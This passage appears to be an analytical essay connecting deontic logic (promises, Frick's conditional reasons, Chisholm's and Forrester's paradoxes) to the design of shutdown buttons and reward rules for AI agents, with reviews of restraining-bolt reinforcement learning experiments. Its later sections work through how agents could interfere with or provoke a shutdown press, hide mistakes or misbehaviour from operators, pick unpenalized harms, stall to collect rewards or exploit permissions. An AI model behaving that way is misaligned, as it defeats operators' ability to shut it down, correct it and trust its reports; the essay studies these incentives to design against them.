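This pattern depends on how one values keeping promises. *Promising to Do Wrong* illustrates this with an example in which Baker can fund either a Classics or a History department. Funding Classics has a value of 8 and funding History a value of 10, while keeping a promise has a value of 5 and breaking one −5. Once Baker has promised the money to Classics, keeping the promise has a total value of 13 (8 + 5) and breaking it 5 (10 − 5), so Baker should keep it.

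A problem arises if Baker counts the 5 points for keeping a promise when deciding whether to make one. Giving the money to History without a promise is worth 10 points, but promising it first and then paying is worth 15, so Baker should promise even if nobody has asked. The same reasoning makes every promise that Baker can keep worth making.

If keeping a promise earned no points but breaking one still lost 5, a promise to Classics would still bind Baker, since keeping it would be worth 8 and breaking it 5. But Baker would gain nothing by promising, because the best option would be to give the money to History, with or without a promise to do so.

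### Frick's conditional reasons

The philosopher Jan Narveson noticed in the 1960s that many people think about having children much as they think about making promises. They believe there is a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be miserable, but no moral reason to create someone merely because that person's life would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Frick (2020), in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry*, defends it with a theory he developed in his doctoral dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014).

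His target is the idea that whatever is good should exist in the largest possible amount. On that view, if it is good for existing people to be happy, it is also good to add happy people. Frick thinks this gets the explanation the wrong way round. In the dissertation, his argument that a person's future happiness is no reason to create that person goes as follows:

1. People's well-being matters only because people themselves matter.
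2. A person matters because of moral status, which depends on properties of that person, such as the ability to choose ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. If nobody creates a certain happy person, the absence of that person's happiness is therefore not a matter of moral concern.
5. If there were a moral reason to create someone just for the sake of their happiness, ignoring it would be a matter of moral concern. So there is no such reason.

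The argument is weakest where it moves from the world without the person to the decision-maker's reasons. A critic can accept that nobody is worse off in the empty world and still say that the person would matter if created, which is reason enough to create them. *against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions under the name "state-regarding reasons", which he first introduces as reasons to cause valuable things to exist. Even if happiness matters only for people's sake, there might still be a reason to create more happy people.

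The argument also seems to remove the reason not to create a miserable person. If nobody creates one, the absence of that misery is not a concern for anyone who exists in the resulting world either. Frick therefore needs another way to explain why creating a miserable life is wrong, and he uses what he calls a normative standard, which applies to some outcomes and not to others. There is a reason to avoid an outcome that fails the standard but no reason to bring about one that passes.

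For example, a climber on Mount Everest needs a working oxygen mask. Lacking one is a reason to stay at home, but owning one is not a reason to climb the mountain. Frick acknowledges that this notion already contains the asymmetry, and that using it without the earlier argument would beg the question.

### Why Frick gives the reason wide scope

Frick expresses such a standard as a wide-scope reason to make it true that, if one creates a person, that person has a life at least worth living. He rejects the narrow-scope version, on which the reason arises only once someone has created the person. A reason that arises only then cannot count against creating a child who would suffer terribly from an incurable disease whatever anyone did.

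A wide-scope reason has to lead to plain reasons somehow. Following the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, Frick proposes two limited rules of detachment. If nobody can still change the fact that p, there is a plain reason to do q, so parents who have created a child have a reason to give it a good life. If nobody can change the fact that q will not happen, there is a plain reason to avoid p, so parents who could not give a child a good life have a reason not to create it.

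Neither rule ever produces a reason to bring about p. As Aaron (2022) explains in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, the only way to go against a wide-scope reason is to have p without q. Making p true never helps to avoid that combination.

Frick's rules only partly fit the shutdown button. After a press, they give the agent a reason to shut down, as they should. But if a broken switch prevents the agent from shutting down, the rules give it a reason to prevent the press, because a press would lead it to breach its duty. The designers would want it to report the fault and let the operator press the button anyway, so that somebody would learn of the problem and cut the power.

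Philosophers have had a related dispute about the principle that people should take the means to their ends. Suppose a man intends to poison his aunt and has to buy arsenic to do it. On a narrow-scope reading, his intention gives him a reason to buy the arsenic. On a wide-scope reading, he has a reason to either buy it or give up the intention. Frick does not endorse the wide-scope reading, but he argues that his own rules would be compatible with it. As long as the man can still decide whether to buy the arsenic, he can also drop his plan, so the plan is never a settled fact that would give him an unconditional reason to buy it.

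The poisoner should be free to make the condition of his duty false, and ideally he would, but the shutdown agent should not have that freedom, because the operator decides whether to press the button. A wide-scope duty is therefore safe only when whoever has it may properly control its condition. For a shutdown button, designers would have to add a separate duty not to interfere with the press.

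### Objections to the parallel with promises

Aaron disputes most of what Frick builds on the promise. He argues that promising provides no evidence for the claim about happy people, and that Frick fails to explain the asymmetry together with another common intuition. That intuition is that anyone choosing between creating a fairly happy person and creating a different, happier one has a reason to create the happier one. Aaron also mentions an experiment by Dean Spears in which nearly three-quarters of participants said there are reasons to create people just because they would be happy, but he doesn't trust the result because he thinks confounding factors make it unreliable.

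Greenspan's approach to detachment has also been challenged, for example in *Conditional Obligation* (1983), a University of Toronto dissertation. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) judge Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones.

The happier of the two possible people is hard to fit into a single ranking of outcomes. If creating nobody is exactly as good as creating the fairly happy person, and exactly as good as creating the happier one, then the two people must be equally good to create. This contradicts the intuition that creating the happier one is better. One way to avoid the contradiction is to let the comparison between two outcomes depend on which others are available, and Frick's dissertation challenges a version of the principle that forbids this.

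An ordinary reward function can't avoid the problem this way, because it gives each outcome one fixed number. Suppose the stockroom agent can shut down quickly or slowly after a press, and the designers prefer quickly. They can give a quick shutdown the same reward as a day with no press, but then a slow shutdown must get less. An agent that expects to shut down slowly will therefore prefer that nobody presses.

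These disputes are mostly about children. A shutdown order is much more like a promise, since few people would think a day better just because someone was given an extra order and obeyed it. Aaron objects to using promises as evidence about children, so Frick's explanation of promises could still hold even if his account of procreation failed.

### Fehige on satisfied preferences

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, reaches a similar asymmetry by asking whether it does any good to create a new preference and then satisfy it. If somebody secretly gave you a craving for pickled walnuts and left a jar of them at your door, you would have a satisfied preference where before you had neither the craving nor the walnuts.

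Fehige's position has three parts:

1. How good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He adopts this as an assumption.
2. Other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good. Fehige calls this antifrustrationism and defends it at length.
3. A frustrated preference makes the world worse.

The person who gave you both the craving and the walnuts has therefore done you no good, though giving you the craving without the walnuts would have been bad. The encyclopedia article *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige's summary, "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers." On this view, if having no preference scores 0, a satisfied preference also scores 0 and a frustrated one scores less. Someone who wants as many satisfied preferences as possible would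 give a satisfied preference a positive score, and would then have a reason to create cravings in order to satisfy them.

Cliffipedia, an online encyclopedia, reports two objections. One is to the assumption that only preferences count. Eating the walnuts is pleasant, and if pleasure is good in itself, the gift may have done you some good. The other is that a world with nobody in it has no frustrated preferences, so it ranks above a world whose inhabitants have moderate pleasure and minor suffering, which most people find hard to accept.

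Any rule that counts only failures faces the problem of the empty world. Almost every life contains some frustrated preference, and on Fehige's scale no number of satisfied preferences can make up for it, so the safest course is to create no preferences. Similarly, someone who loses points for every broken promise and gains none for keeping one will avoid making any promise they might have to break. Frick's standard is more lenient, since a life worth living passes it despite some frustrations.

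### The readings and the reward rules

These works do not compare their conditionals with compliance bonuses and violation penalties. The comparison below is an inference from the definitions above and the stockroom payoffs. The value of the agent's work is set to zero to isolate the effect of the duty.

With a violation penalty alone, the agent then gets 0 if the button isn't pressed, 0 if it obeys a press and a negative number if it ignores one. This matches the wide-scope obligation, under which only a press without a shutdown counts against the agent, and preventing the press is as good as obeying it. Fehige's scale for preferences has the same structure.

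With a compliance bonus alone, the agent gets 0 if nobody presses, a positive number if it obeys a press and 0 if it ignores one. The narrow-scope reading, p → O(q), is the nearest match, though a poor one. In both cases the agent has nothing to gain or lose by shutting down until somebody presses. But under p → O(q), an agent that ignores a press has breached a duty, while the bonus gives it the same 0 as an agent that never received the order. Nothing in p → O(q) makes it good to have come under the duty, whereas the bonus rewards "p and q". As a duty, that would be O(p and q), which in standard deontic logic implies O(p), meaning that there ought to be a press.

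When the work has value again, worlds can be ranked by the agent's total reward. "Ought" then means only what gives the agent the most reward. In the table, the work is worth 10 points.

| Reward rule | Quiet day | Agent obeys a press | Agent ignores a press | O(p → q) | O(q\|p) | Duty about the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 | true | true | There ought to be a press |
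| Penalty of 12 | 10 | 0 | −2 | true | true | There ought to be no press |
| Penalty of 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 | true | false | There ought to be no press |
| Bonus of 10 and penalty of 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | true | true | None |

The wide-scope obligation is true in every row. In the row with a penalty of 3, where the agent would ignore a press, it is true only because the best day has no press. A designer who checked that the agent's best plan never included a disobeyed order could therefore approve an agent that disobeys every order it fails to prevent.

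The dyadic obligation is a better test of obedience, since it is false in exactly that row. But it is true both of the agent that seeks the press and of the one that avoids it. To get an agent that obeys and doesn't try to influence whether the button is pressed, the designers need O(q|p) and a separate requirement that the best day with a press be exactly as good as the best day without one. The second requirement is needed because O(q|p) compares days with a press only with one another.

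## Duties that follow a breach, and rewards for making amends

Operators often press a shutdown button because the agent has already done something wrong. The duty to shut down is then a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan define as one that is in force only if another obligation has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the simple example that if you have done something bad, you should make amends. The duty to pay a fine for a late library book is another example. Such duties matter because people do break rules, but standard deontic logic cannot express them properly. An agent that earns a reward for meeting them may also gain by committing the breach.

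### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm's puzzle of 1963, which has the same structure as the courier and the gate, consists of four sentences. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

This is an ordinary situation. Jones is letting his neighbors down, and he would make things worse by having them wait for him. The sentences seem consistent and independent, in that none follows from the rest. A good translation into logic should preserve both features.

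Let h stand for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". Sentence 1 is then O(h) and sentence 4 is "not h". In sentence 2 the "ought" comes before the whole conditional, which suggests O(h → t). In sentence 3 it comes after the "if", which suggests not h → O(not t). A contradiction follows:

- O(h) means that Jones goes in every best world.
- O(h → t) means that in every best world where he goes, he also tells. Since he goes in all of them, he tells in all of them, so O(t) is true.
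- Jones does not in fact go, so not h → O(not t) yields O(not t). He therefore tells in none of the best worlds.
- There is at least one best world, and in that world Jones would have to both tell and not tell.

The obvious remedy, translating sentences 2 and 3 differently, creates redundancy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, giving both the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant, and swapping their forms makes both redundant.

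| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | not h → O(not t) | Contradiction |
| O(h → t) | O(not h → not t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| h → O(t) | not h → O(not t) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| h → O(t) | O(not h → not t) | Both of these happen |

The redundancy shows that the translation has lost the meaning of the sentence. In the second row, Jones never stays at home in the best worlds, so both sentence 3 and "if he does not go, he tells" hold there. The logic therefore does not specify what he should do if he stays at home.

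Allowing duties to conflict also fails to resolve the contradiction, because two contradictory duties can both hold in such a logic only if there are no best worlds. Any statement then holds trivially in all the best worlds, so Jones would have a duty to tell, a duty not to tell and a duty to do everything else, including harmful acts.

Promises raise a subtler problem. Suppose you promise to help a friend on Friday. You ought to keep the promise, and if you don't, you ought to apologize on Saturday. If you break it, many logical systems combine the two duties into a single duty to keep the promise and apologize for not having kept it. This result, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity, isn't a contradiction, but people wouldn't accept it as advice.

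The problem may not come from conditionals. Saint Croix and Thomason (2014), in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, get the same odd result without any "if": Jones ought to help his neighbors, but he won't, so he ought to tell them that he isn't coming. In standard logics, it follows that he ought to both help them and tell them he isn't coming. Saint Croix and Thomason conclude that what someone "ought" to do depends on which options the speaker treats as still open.

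They illustrate this with a card game in which Jones chooses twice between a queen and a two. He wins $500 for choosing the queen both times, nothing for the queen and then the two, $250 for the two and then the queen, and $350 for the two both times. He ought to start with the queen. But if he starts with the two, he ought to choose it again, since $350 is more than $250. This doesn't conflict with the advice to start with the queen, because he can no longer win $500 once he has started with the two.

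### Forrester's gentle murder

James Forrester's puzzle of 1984 needs only one conditional duty. The law forbids Smith to murder Jones. It also requires that if Smith does murder Jones, he do it gently. Smith goes ahead with the murder, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Smith murders Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
4. Anyone who murders gently also murders.
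5. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The last line contradicts the law that Smith started with. Line 3 follows by factual detachment. Line 5 uses the inheritance rule, under which anything that follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. Standard deontic logic contains this rule because if Smith murders gently in all the best worlds, he murders in all of them.

Inheritance causes trouble in other cases too. Arthur Prior pointed out in 1958 that if Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, the rule implies that Smith ought to have been robbed. Similarly, if an agent is ordered to shut down after misbehaving, and we express that duty as "the agent misbehaves and then shuts down", the rule implies that the agent ought to misbehave.

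Forrester's case is harder than Chisholm's for supporters of factual detachment. They can call Jones's duty to tell his neighbors merely ideal, as they do with the open gate. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is hard to accept that a murderer's duty not to kill is merely ideal because he is going to kill.

### Replies and what they give up

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied to Forrester in 1985 that the puzzle rests on a confusion about scope, meaning how much of a sentence the word "ought" covers. On his reading, if there is going to be a murder, the duty covers only its gentleness, so line 5 no longer follows. This works for duties about how somebody does a thing, but not for Chisholm's sentences, in which telling and going are separate acts. Lou Goble replied in 1991 that Forrester's paradox goes deeper than a confusion about scope.

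Other philosophers reject inheritance. That blocks line 5 and Prior's robbery, but inheritance also supports inferences that everyone wants. For example, if Smith ought not to murder Jones, then he ought not to murder him gently, or while dancing. Logicians usually derive this by inheritance, since not murdering Jones implies not murdering him gently. Those who reject inheritance have to find another reason why gentle murder is forbidden.

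Dyadic obligation, O(q|p), handles both puzzles with a ranking of worlds. For Chisholm, suppose the ranking from best to worst is: Jones goes and tells, he goes without telling, he stays at home without telling, and he stays at home after saying he would come. The best world overall contains h, so O(h) is true. The best world where he goes contains t, and the best world where he stays at home does not. All four sentences are true together, and swapping the last two worlds makes only sentence 3 false. For Forrester, the ranking is no murder, then a gentle murder, then a brutal one.

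The drawback is that O(not t) no longer follows from the fact that Jones stays at home. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, describe two different dyadic operators that logicians have proposed for Chisholm's puzzle, and argue that each captures only part of what "ought" means. The usual compromise allows the inference only once the condition is settled. But Jones has to decide whether to call his neighbors while he can still go, when his staying at home is not yet settled. Smith's case is harder because the murder and its gentleness happen together, so there may be no moment when the murder is settled and he can still choose to be gentle.

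José Carmo and Andrew Jones use separate operators for ideal and actual duties. In the promise example, your ideal duty is to keep the promise and not apologize, and your actual duty is to apologize. Since these are different kinds of duty, they do not contradict each other, and the system also avoids the pragmatic oddity. But whether the system counts something as fixed depends partly on what people have decided to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that deciding on Monday to break the promise would then be enough to replace your actual duty to keep it with a duty to apologize. You can change your mind until Friday, so the duty to help should still guide you.

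Defeasible rules hold in normal cases, but other rules can override them in special ones. Daniel Bonevac proposed in 1998 that the conditional in Chisholm's sentences is of this kind, and that factual detachment takes priority over deontic detachment. The broken promise then produces a duty to apologize, and the competing duty not to apologize never arises. This removes the contradiction but makes a breach look like an exception. The duty to take a choking child to the hospital overrides the duty to meet a friend for lunch, but somebody who misses the lunch out of laziness has violated a duty that still applied.

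*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses rules about cottage fences to show the difference between an exception to a duty and a duty that follows a breach. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside rule is a true exception to the ban, and in the paper's version it also removes the requirement that the fence be white. The white-paint rule is not an exception, because a white fence inland is still a violation, though a lesser one. The program represents each duty as a constraint with a penalty for breaking it, and looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty, dealing with the most important constraints first. Someone has to classify and rank the duties before the program can run, so the logic no longer determines which duty matters more.

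### When making amends pays

These replies concern which duties follow from which others, not what an agent will do. A consistent set of duties can still be paired with rewards that make breaking them worthwhile, and an agent may behave well even though nobody has found a satisfactory logic for its duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, want a deontic logic for their agents because it separates how an agent behaves from how it should behave.

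Changing one prize in Jones's card game is enough to create an incentive problem. If the prize for choosing the two both times were $600 instead of $350, Jones would still do well to choose the two again after choosing it once, but he would now also do well to choose it the first time.

The following model is an illustration and does not come from the works above. The stockroom agent must not send parcels to the wrong address. If it does, it must get the parcel back, send it to the right customer and apologize. A breach gains the agent *g* points and costs it a penalty of *a*. Making amends costs *m* points and earns a bonus of *b*. If the agent keeps the rule, it gets 0. If it breaks the rule and makes amends, it gets

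*g* + *b* − *a* − *m*.

The agent therefore gains by breaking the rule and then making amends when *g* + *b* is greater than *a* + *m*. Suppose the agent gains nothing from using a wrong address, loses 5 points to the penalty and 2 in making amends, and receives a bonus of 10. It gains 3 points each time it sends a parcel to the wrong address in order to get it back. If the designers replace the bonus with a penalty of 120 for failing to make amends, the agent still makes amends after a breach, but it loses 7 points overall.

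| *g* | *a* | *m* | Bonus for amends | Penalty for no amends | Breach without amends | Breach with amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 | −5 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 120 | −125 | −7 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −5 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 120 | −117 | 1 |

A bonus of 6 also works in the third row, as would any bonus between 2 and 7. The agent loses 2 points by making amends, so a bonus above 2 is enough to make it do so. It loses 7 points from the breach and the amends together, so a bonus below 7 doesn't make the breach worthwhile. No such range existed in the stockroom model of the shutdown button. A press carried no penalty of its own, so any bonus large enough to make the agent obey also made it want the press. If a breach brought neither a penalty nor a gain of its own, the range would disappear here too, and the agent would gain *b* −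 *m* from breaking the rule, just as it gained *b* − *T* from a press.

In the fourth row, the agent saves 4 points by not checking addresses on a busy day, and the bonus of 6 is no longer safe. In the last row, it saves 8 points and breaks the rule despite the penalty of 120. Raising that penalty would not help, just as with the penalty for ignoring a press, because the agent is deterred only by the 5 points it loses for the breach and the 2 it loses for the repair.

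The three outcomes, ordered by score, can also serve as the ranking in a dyadic logic. Breaching with amends scores higher than breaching without them in every row, so "given a breach, the agent ought to make amends" is always true. Keeping the rule scores highest only in the second and third rows. The designers want a breach to make the best available day worse, whereas they wanted a press to leave it exactly as good.

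### Mistakes, concealment and counting violations

Even if penalties alone can produce the right ranking, one reason to offer a bonus for making amends is that agents also break rules by mistake, and an agent that makes amends usually reveals what it has done. Suppose the stockroom agent has accidentally misaddressed a parcel. It loses 7 points if it admits the mistake and makes amends. If it hides the mistake, it loses 125 points if somebody finds out and none otherwise, so hiding is the better choice when the chance of discovery is below 5.6%. With a bonus of 6 points for making amends, the agent loses only 1 point by admitting the mistake, so it hides the mistake only when the chance of discovery is below 0.8%.

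The bonus makes the agent much more honest about its mistakes, but the agent would lose only 1 point by committing a breach deliberately. If it finds a way to recover parcels for half a point instead of 2, it gains half a point from each parcel it misaddresses.

Designers who give rewards automatically also need a way to tell a breach with amends from a breach without them. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, found that an earlier method of training agents to follow norms could not do this. It could detect whether an action complied with the norms, but not which of two non-compliant actions complied more, so an agent trained this way has no reason to make amends. Neufeld's remedy is to count violations. In the stockroom example, keeping the rule would count as 0 violations, a wrong address followed by amends as 1, and a wrong address without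 amends as 2. If the agent lost 5 points for each violation, it would get 0, −7 and −10, the order the designers want.

Rewarding the agent for the number of duties it fulfills instead would bring back the incentive to commit breaches. Suppose a program derives the agent's plain duties by factual detachment and rewards the agent for each one it fulfills. On a day without breaches, the program derives no duty to apologize and gives no reward for an apology. After a breach, it derives that duty and rewards the agent for fulfilling it, so each breach gives the agent another reward to earn. Under this scheme, Smith would get credit for gentleness by committing a gentle murder.

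A designer can also refuse to let an agent trade breaches for points. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a drone that carries hazardous material across a city. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point for each non-hospital square it occupies, so it takes the shortest route, which may go too close to a playground. They give the drone an explicit duty to avoid the playground with high probability, rather than adding a penalty, and adjust its policy so that it earns as much as it can while meeting that duty.

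Under a strict constraint of this kind, no bonus for amends could make up for a breach. But the drone goes in an unintended direction 30% of the time, so a duty to avoid the playground in every case might be impossible to meet. In one of their examples, the drone must avoid it in at least 75% of possible runs. If an agent gained 3 points from every breach with amends, it would have a reason to break the rule as often as that limit allows, in up to 25% of runs.

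### Misbehaving to get the order

A shutdown order given because the agent has misbehaved links the two models, since the breach helps bring about the trigger. If the agent can plan ahead, the bonus for complying rewards the whole sequence of misbehaving, being told to stop, and stopping, though designers may think of it as a reward for stopping when told to.

Suppose again that the day's work is worth *T* and that the agent gets *b* for obeying a press. Misbehaving raises the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9, gains the agent *g* directly and costs it a penalty of *a*. For an agent that will obey, the gain from misbehaving is

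*g* − *a* + 0.8 × (*b* − *T*).

If the work is worth 10 points, the bonus is 12, and the act that provokes a press brings no direct gain, any penalty above 1.6 points deters the agent. But designers who worry about disobedience may offer a much larger bonus, such as 60. The agent then gains 40 points by provoking a press, minus the penalty for the act.

Giving worse acts larger penalties may not keep the misbehavior small. Suppose that losing a few parcels carries a penalty of 5 points and raises the chance that the shutdown button is pressed from 0.1 to 0.3, while wrecking the customer records carries a penalty of 20 points and raises that chance to 0.9. With a bonus of 60, the agent gains a net 5 points by losing the parcels and 20 by wrecking the records. It chooses the act with four times the penalty because that act is much more likely to get it shut down.

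Designers can set *a* only for misbehavior that they have thought of and can detect. For all other misbehavior, which is largely what a shutdown button is for, *a* is zero. An agent that wanted to alarm its operator with the smallest penalty would therefore do best to find something harmful that nobody has thought to penalize.

Replacing the bonus with a penalty of 120 for ignoring a press removes the incentive to misbehave. The agent still obeys, and it now expects to lose 8 points of work if it misbehaves, on top of any penalty for the act itself. However, it also has a reason to hide anything that might lead the operator to press.

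The balanced rule, with a bonus equal to *T* and a small penalty for disobeying, removes an agent's reasons to provoke a shutdown order or hide from one, but it also stops shutdown from being a deterrent. An agent that gains 3 points from unpenalized misbehavior will misbehave even if the operator will probably shut it down. Under the penalty-only rule, the same agent would gain 3 points but lose 8, so it would not misbehave.

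The designers could instead withhold the bonus whenever the agent's own misbehavior led to the press, and rely on the penalty for disobedience to make it shut down. This works only if they can find out what caused the press. With a bonus of 12, investigators would have to trace about 15% of provoked presses to the agent to keep it from gaining by unpenalized misbehavior. With a bonus of 60, they would have to trace about 74%, and the agent would do best to choose misbehavior that looks like someone else's mistake.

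## Experiments that reward compliance or punish violation

Several research groups have trained agents to follow rules while doing another job, and one group found that an agent rewarded for compliance may stop working altogether. The duties in these experiments concern trees, bandits, sunsets and ghosts in simple computer games, and no game contains a person whose decision brings a duty into force. The experiments therefore show whether agents comply and whether they stall, but not whether an agent would manipulate a person to bring a duty into force.

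### The restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to add rules to a reinforcement learning agent that already has a task. The name comes from a device that owners use to limit what their droids do in the *Star Wars* films. In one example, a robot serves refreshments at a party and earns reward for each delivery. The hosts want it to give every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot can't see how old the guests are or what they have already had, but the restraining bolt has its own sensors for this.

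Whether the robot has followed such a rule depends on the whole evening so far. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The bolt then works as follows:

1. A program translates the rule into a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur.
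2. Some of these states are accepting states. The automaton is in one of them exactly when the events so far satisfy the rule.
3. At each time step when the automaton is in an accepting state, the bolt gives the agent extra reward on top of what it earns from its task.
4. The bolt also tells the agent which state the automaton is in, so that the agent can act differently at different stages of the rule.

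De Giacomo and colleagues prove that when an agent gets extra reward for following a rule, a standard learning method can find the policy with the largest total reward. This doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys, since breaking the rule may still earn more reward overall, and they leave open how large the extra reward should be. In one test, two agents played the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, under the rule that they clear the columns from left to right. One agent could only move its paddle, while the other could also shoot. Both learned to follow the rule with the same restraining bolt.

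### Why the merchant stalls

An agent can satisfy a conditional duty by doing nothing, unlike the Breakout rule, which requires it to get something done. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan examine such duties in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024). They first write the duty as "always, if p then q", where p is the trigger and q the mandated action. Because "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, until the trigger occurs the automaton stays in an accepting state and the agent earns the extra reward at every step.

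In the stockroom model, a bonus for "not pressed, or pressed and obeyed" could not make the agent stall, because every day was the same length. An agent that can prolong its run can collect such a bonus more often. Neufeld and colleagues observed this in their experiments when agents got stuck in cycles.

They work through a small example from a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and selling it earns 100. In dangerous areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight them off, hand over its goods or try to escape, which always fails. A rule forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant earns *r* points for every step on which it isn't breaking that rule. It starts in a dangerous area and can follow one of three plans:

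- It complies by fighting its way out, extracting ore, leaving the tree alone and selling the ore.
- It takes the wood as well and sells both.
- It stalls by trying to escape again and again, until its injuries end the run after 15 attempts and it loses 50 points.

When the merchant reaches the tree, the wood is worth 50 points immediately and 100 points six steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.14. The merchant loses *r* for that step if it takes the wood, so *r* must be more than 103.14 to make the merchant comply.

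Stalling lasts 15 steps and the trip to market takes 10, so the merchant collects *r* five more times by stalling. Discounted to the start, those five extra rewards are worth about 1.428*r*. Stalling also gives up trade worth 75.37 points and ends in a loss of 50, which discounts to 10.29, for a total of 85.66. The merchant therefore prefers to work only if *r* is below 85.66 ÷ 1.428, or 59.99, and no value of *r* can be both below that and above 103.14.

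A less patient merchant would care less about the extra payments. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same comparisons give limits of about 76 and 123, and any value between them satisfies both. Neufeld and colleagues reply that designers may already have tuned the discount factor to help the agent learn its main task.

The calculation assumes that taking the wood loses the merchant only one payment. Strictly, a rule that begins with "always" stays broken after one violation, so the merchant would lose every later payment too, and an *r* of about 22.0 would be enough to deter it. However, the limit of 59.99 assumes that the merchant stalls to the end. It can instead waste one turn on a hopeless escape and then fight, which gains it one more payment and delays its trade by a step. If a failed escape carries no penalty of its own, this is worth doing once *r* exceeds about 21.6. There is still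 no value of *r* that works, although the two limits are now close together.

The original restraining bolt can give its reward once instead of at every step. De Giacomo and colleagues let designers include a marker in the rule, and this marker becomes true only when the run ends. Stalling then only delays the reward. But a merchant that never goes near a tree gets the same reward as one that walks past a tree and leaves it alone.

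Designers could instead reward the merchant only for steps on which it stands at a tree without taking wood. That would be a compliance bonus in the strict sense, and it would give the merchant an incentive to seek out trees. Neufeld and colleagues did not train an agent on such a rule.

### Punishing violations instead

Their solution is to penalize violations instead of rewarding compliance. The negation of "always, if p then q" is "eventually, p and not q", which describes a violation. They build the automaton from this second formula and subtract points whenever it reaches an accepting state. A step without a violation earns nothing extra, whether or not the trigger holds.

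Neufeld and colleagues trace this design to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 that duty could be reduced to necessity and a sanction. On his account, "it ought to be that p" means that, necessarily, if p is false, a sanction follows. In the reversed bolt, the sanction is a number of points specific to each norm. Anderson's sanction follows every violation by definition, but the bolt can punish only violations its sensors detect.

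The table below applies their formulas to the three plans, again with a discount factor of 0.9 and one lost payment for taking the wood.

| Reward rule | Comply | Take the wood | Stall | What the merchant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points per step without a violation | 401 | 436 | 387 | Takes the wood |
| 80 points per step without a violation | 596 | 612 | 625 | Stalls |
| 110 points per step without a violation | 792 | 787 | 863 | Stalls |
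| Penalty of 110 points per violation | 75 | 71 | −10 | Complies |

The penalty also has to exceed 103.14 to make the merchant leave the wood alone. But raising it further does not make stalling more attractive, so the penalty has no upper limit in this example.

An automaton that checks whether a violation "eventually" occurs would stay in its accepting state permanently after the first violation, because it would remain true that one had occurred. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation, so that the agent stops losing points when it stops breaking the rule and starts losing them again if it breaks the rule once more.

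They tested this with a set of norms called "pacifist". The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5 points for entering one. If it enters one anyway and bandits attack, a contrary-to-duty obligation requires it to hand over its goods, with a penalty of 120 points for refusing. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant behaved as intended at both dangerous areas on its route. It gave up its goods in the first, which it could not avoid, and stayed out of the second, although going through would have brought it more resources. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to obey the ban at the second area, because it would have faced the same punishment either way.

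Besides the 5-point penalty, the merchant had another reason to stay out of the second area, where it would have had to surrender its new goods or lose 120 points. The experimenters had also set the game so that the merchant always moved towards the market. This forced it through the first area, so the test could not show whether the penalties would have kept it at home.

### Exceptions that an agent can create

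The reversed bolt treats a permission as an exception to a ban. In another test, taking wood carried a penalty of 100 points, but the merchant was permitted to take some if it had none. Neufeld and colleagues coded this permission as a reward of 100 points for taking wood while carrying none, which cancels the penalty. The trained merchant took wood exactly once.

The two numbers have to match, much as the bonus for shutting down had to match the value of the agent's work. With a reward of 70, the merchant would lose 30 points for doing something it is allowed to do. With a reward of 130, it would gain 30 points each time it used the permission, in addition to the value of the wood. It would have a reason to get rid of its wood before reaching the next tree so that the exception applied again.

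Even an exact match doesn't remove that reason entirely. Suppose extracting wood is worth 50 points, as in the small example. A merchant that already has wood can throw it away, extract more without penalty, and arrive at the market with as much to sell as before. This is worthwhile if throwing the wood away loses the merchant fewer than 50 points. With the reward of 130, it would be worthwhile for any loss below 80.

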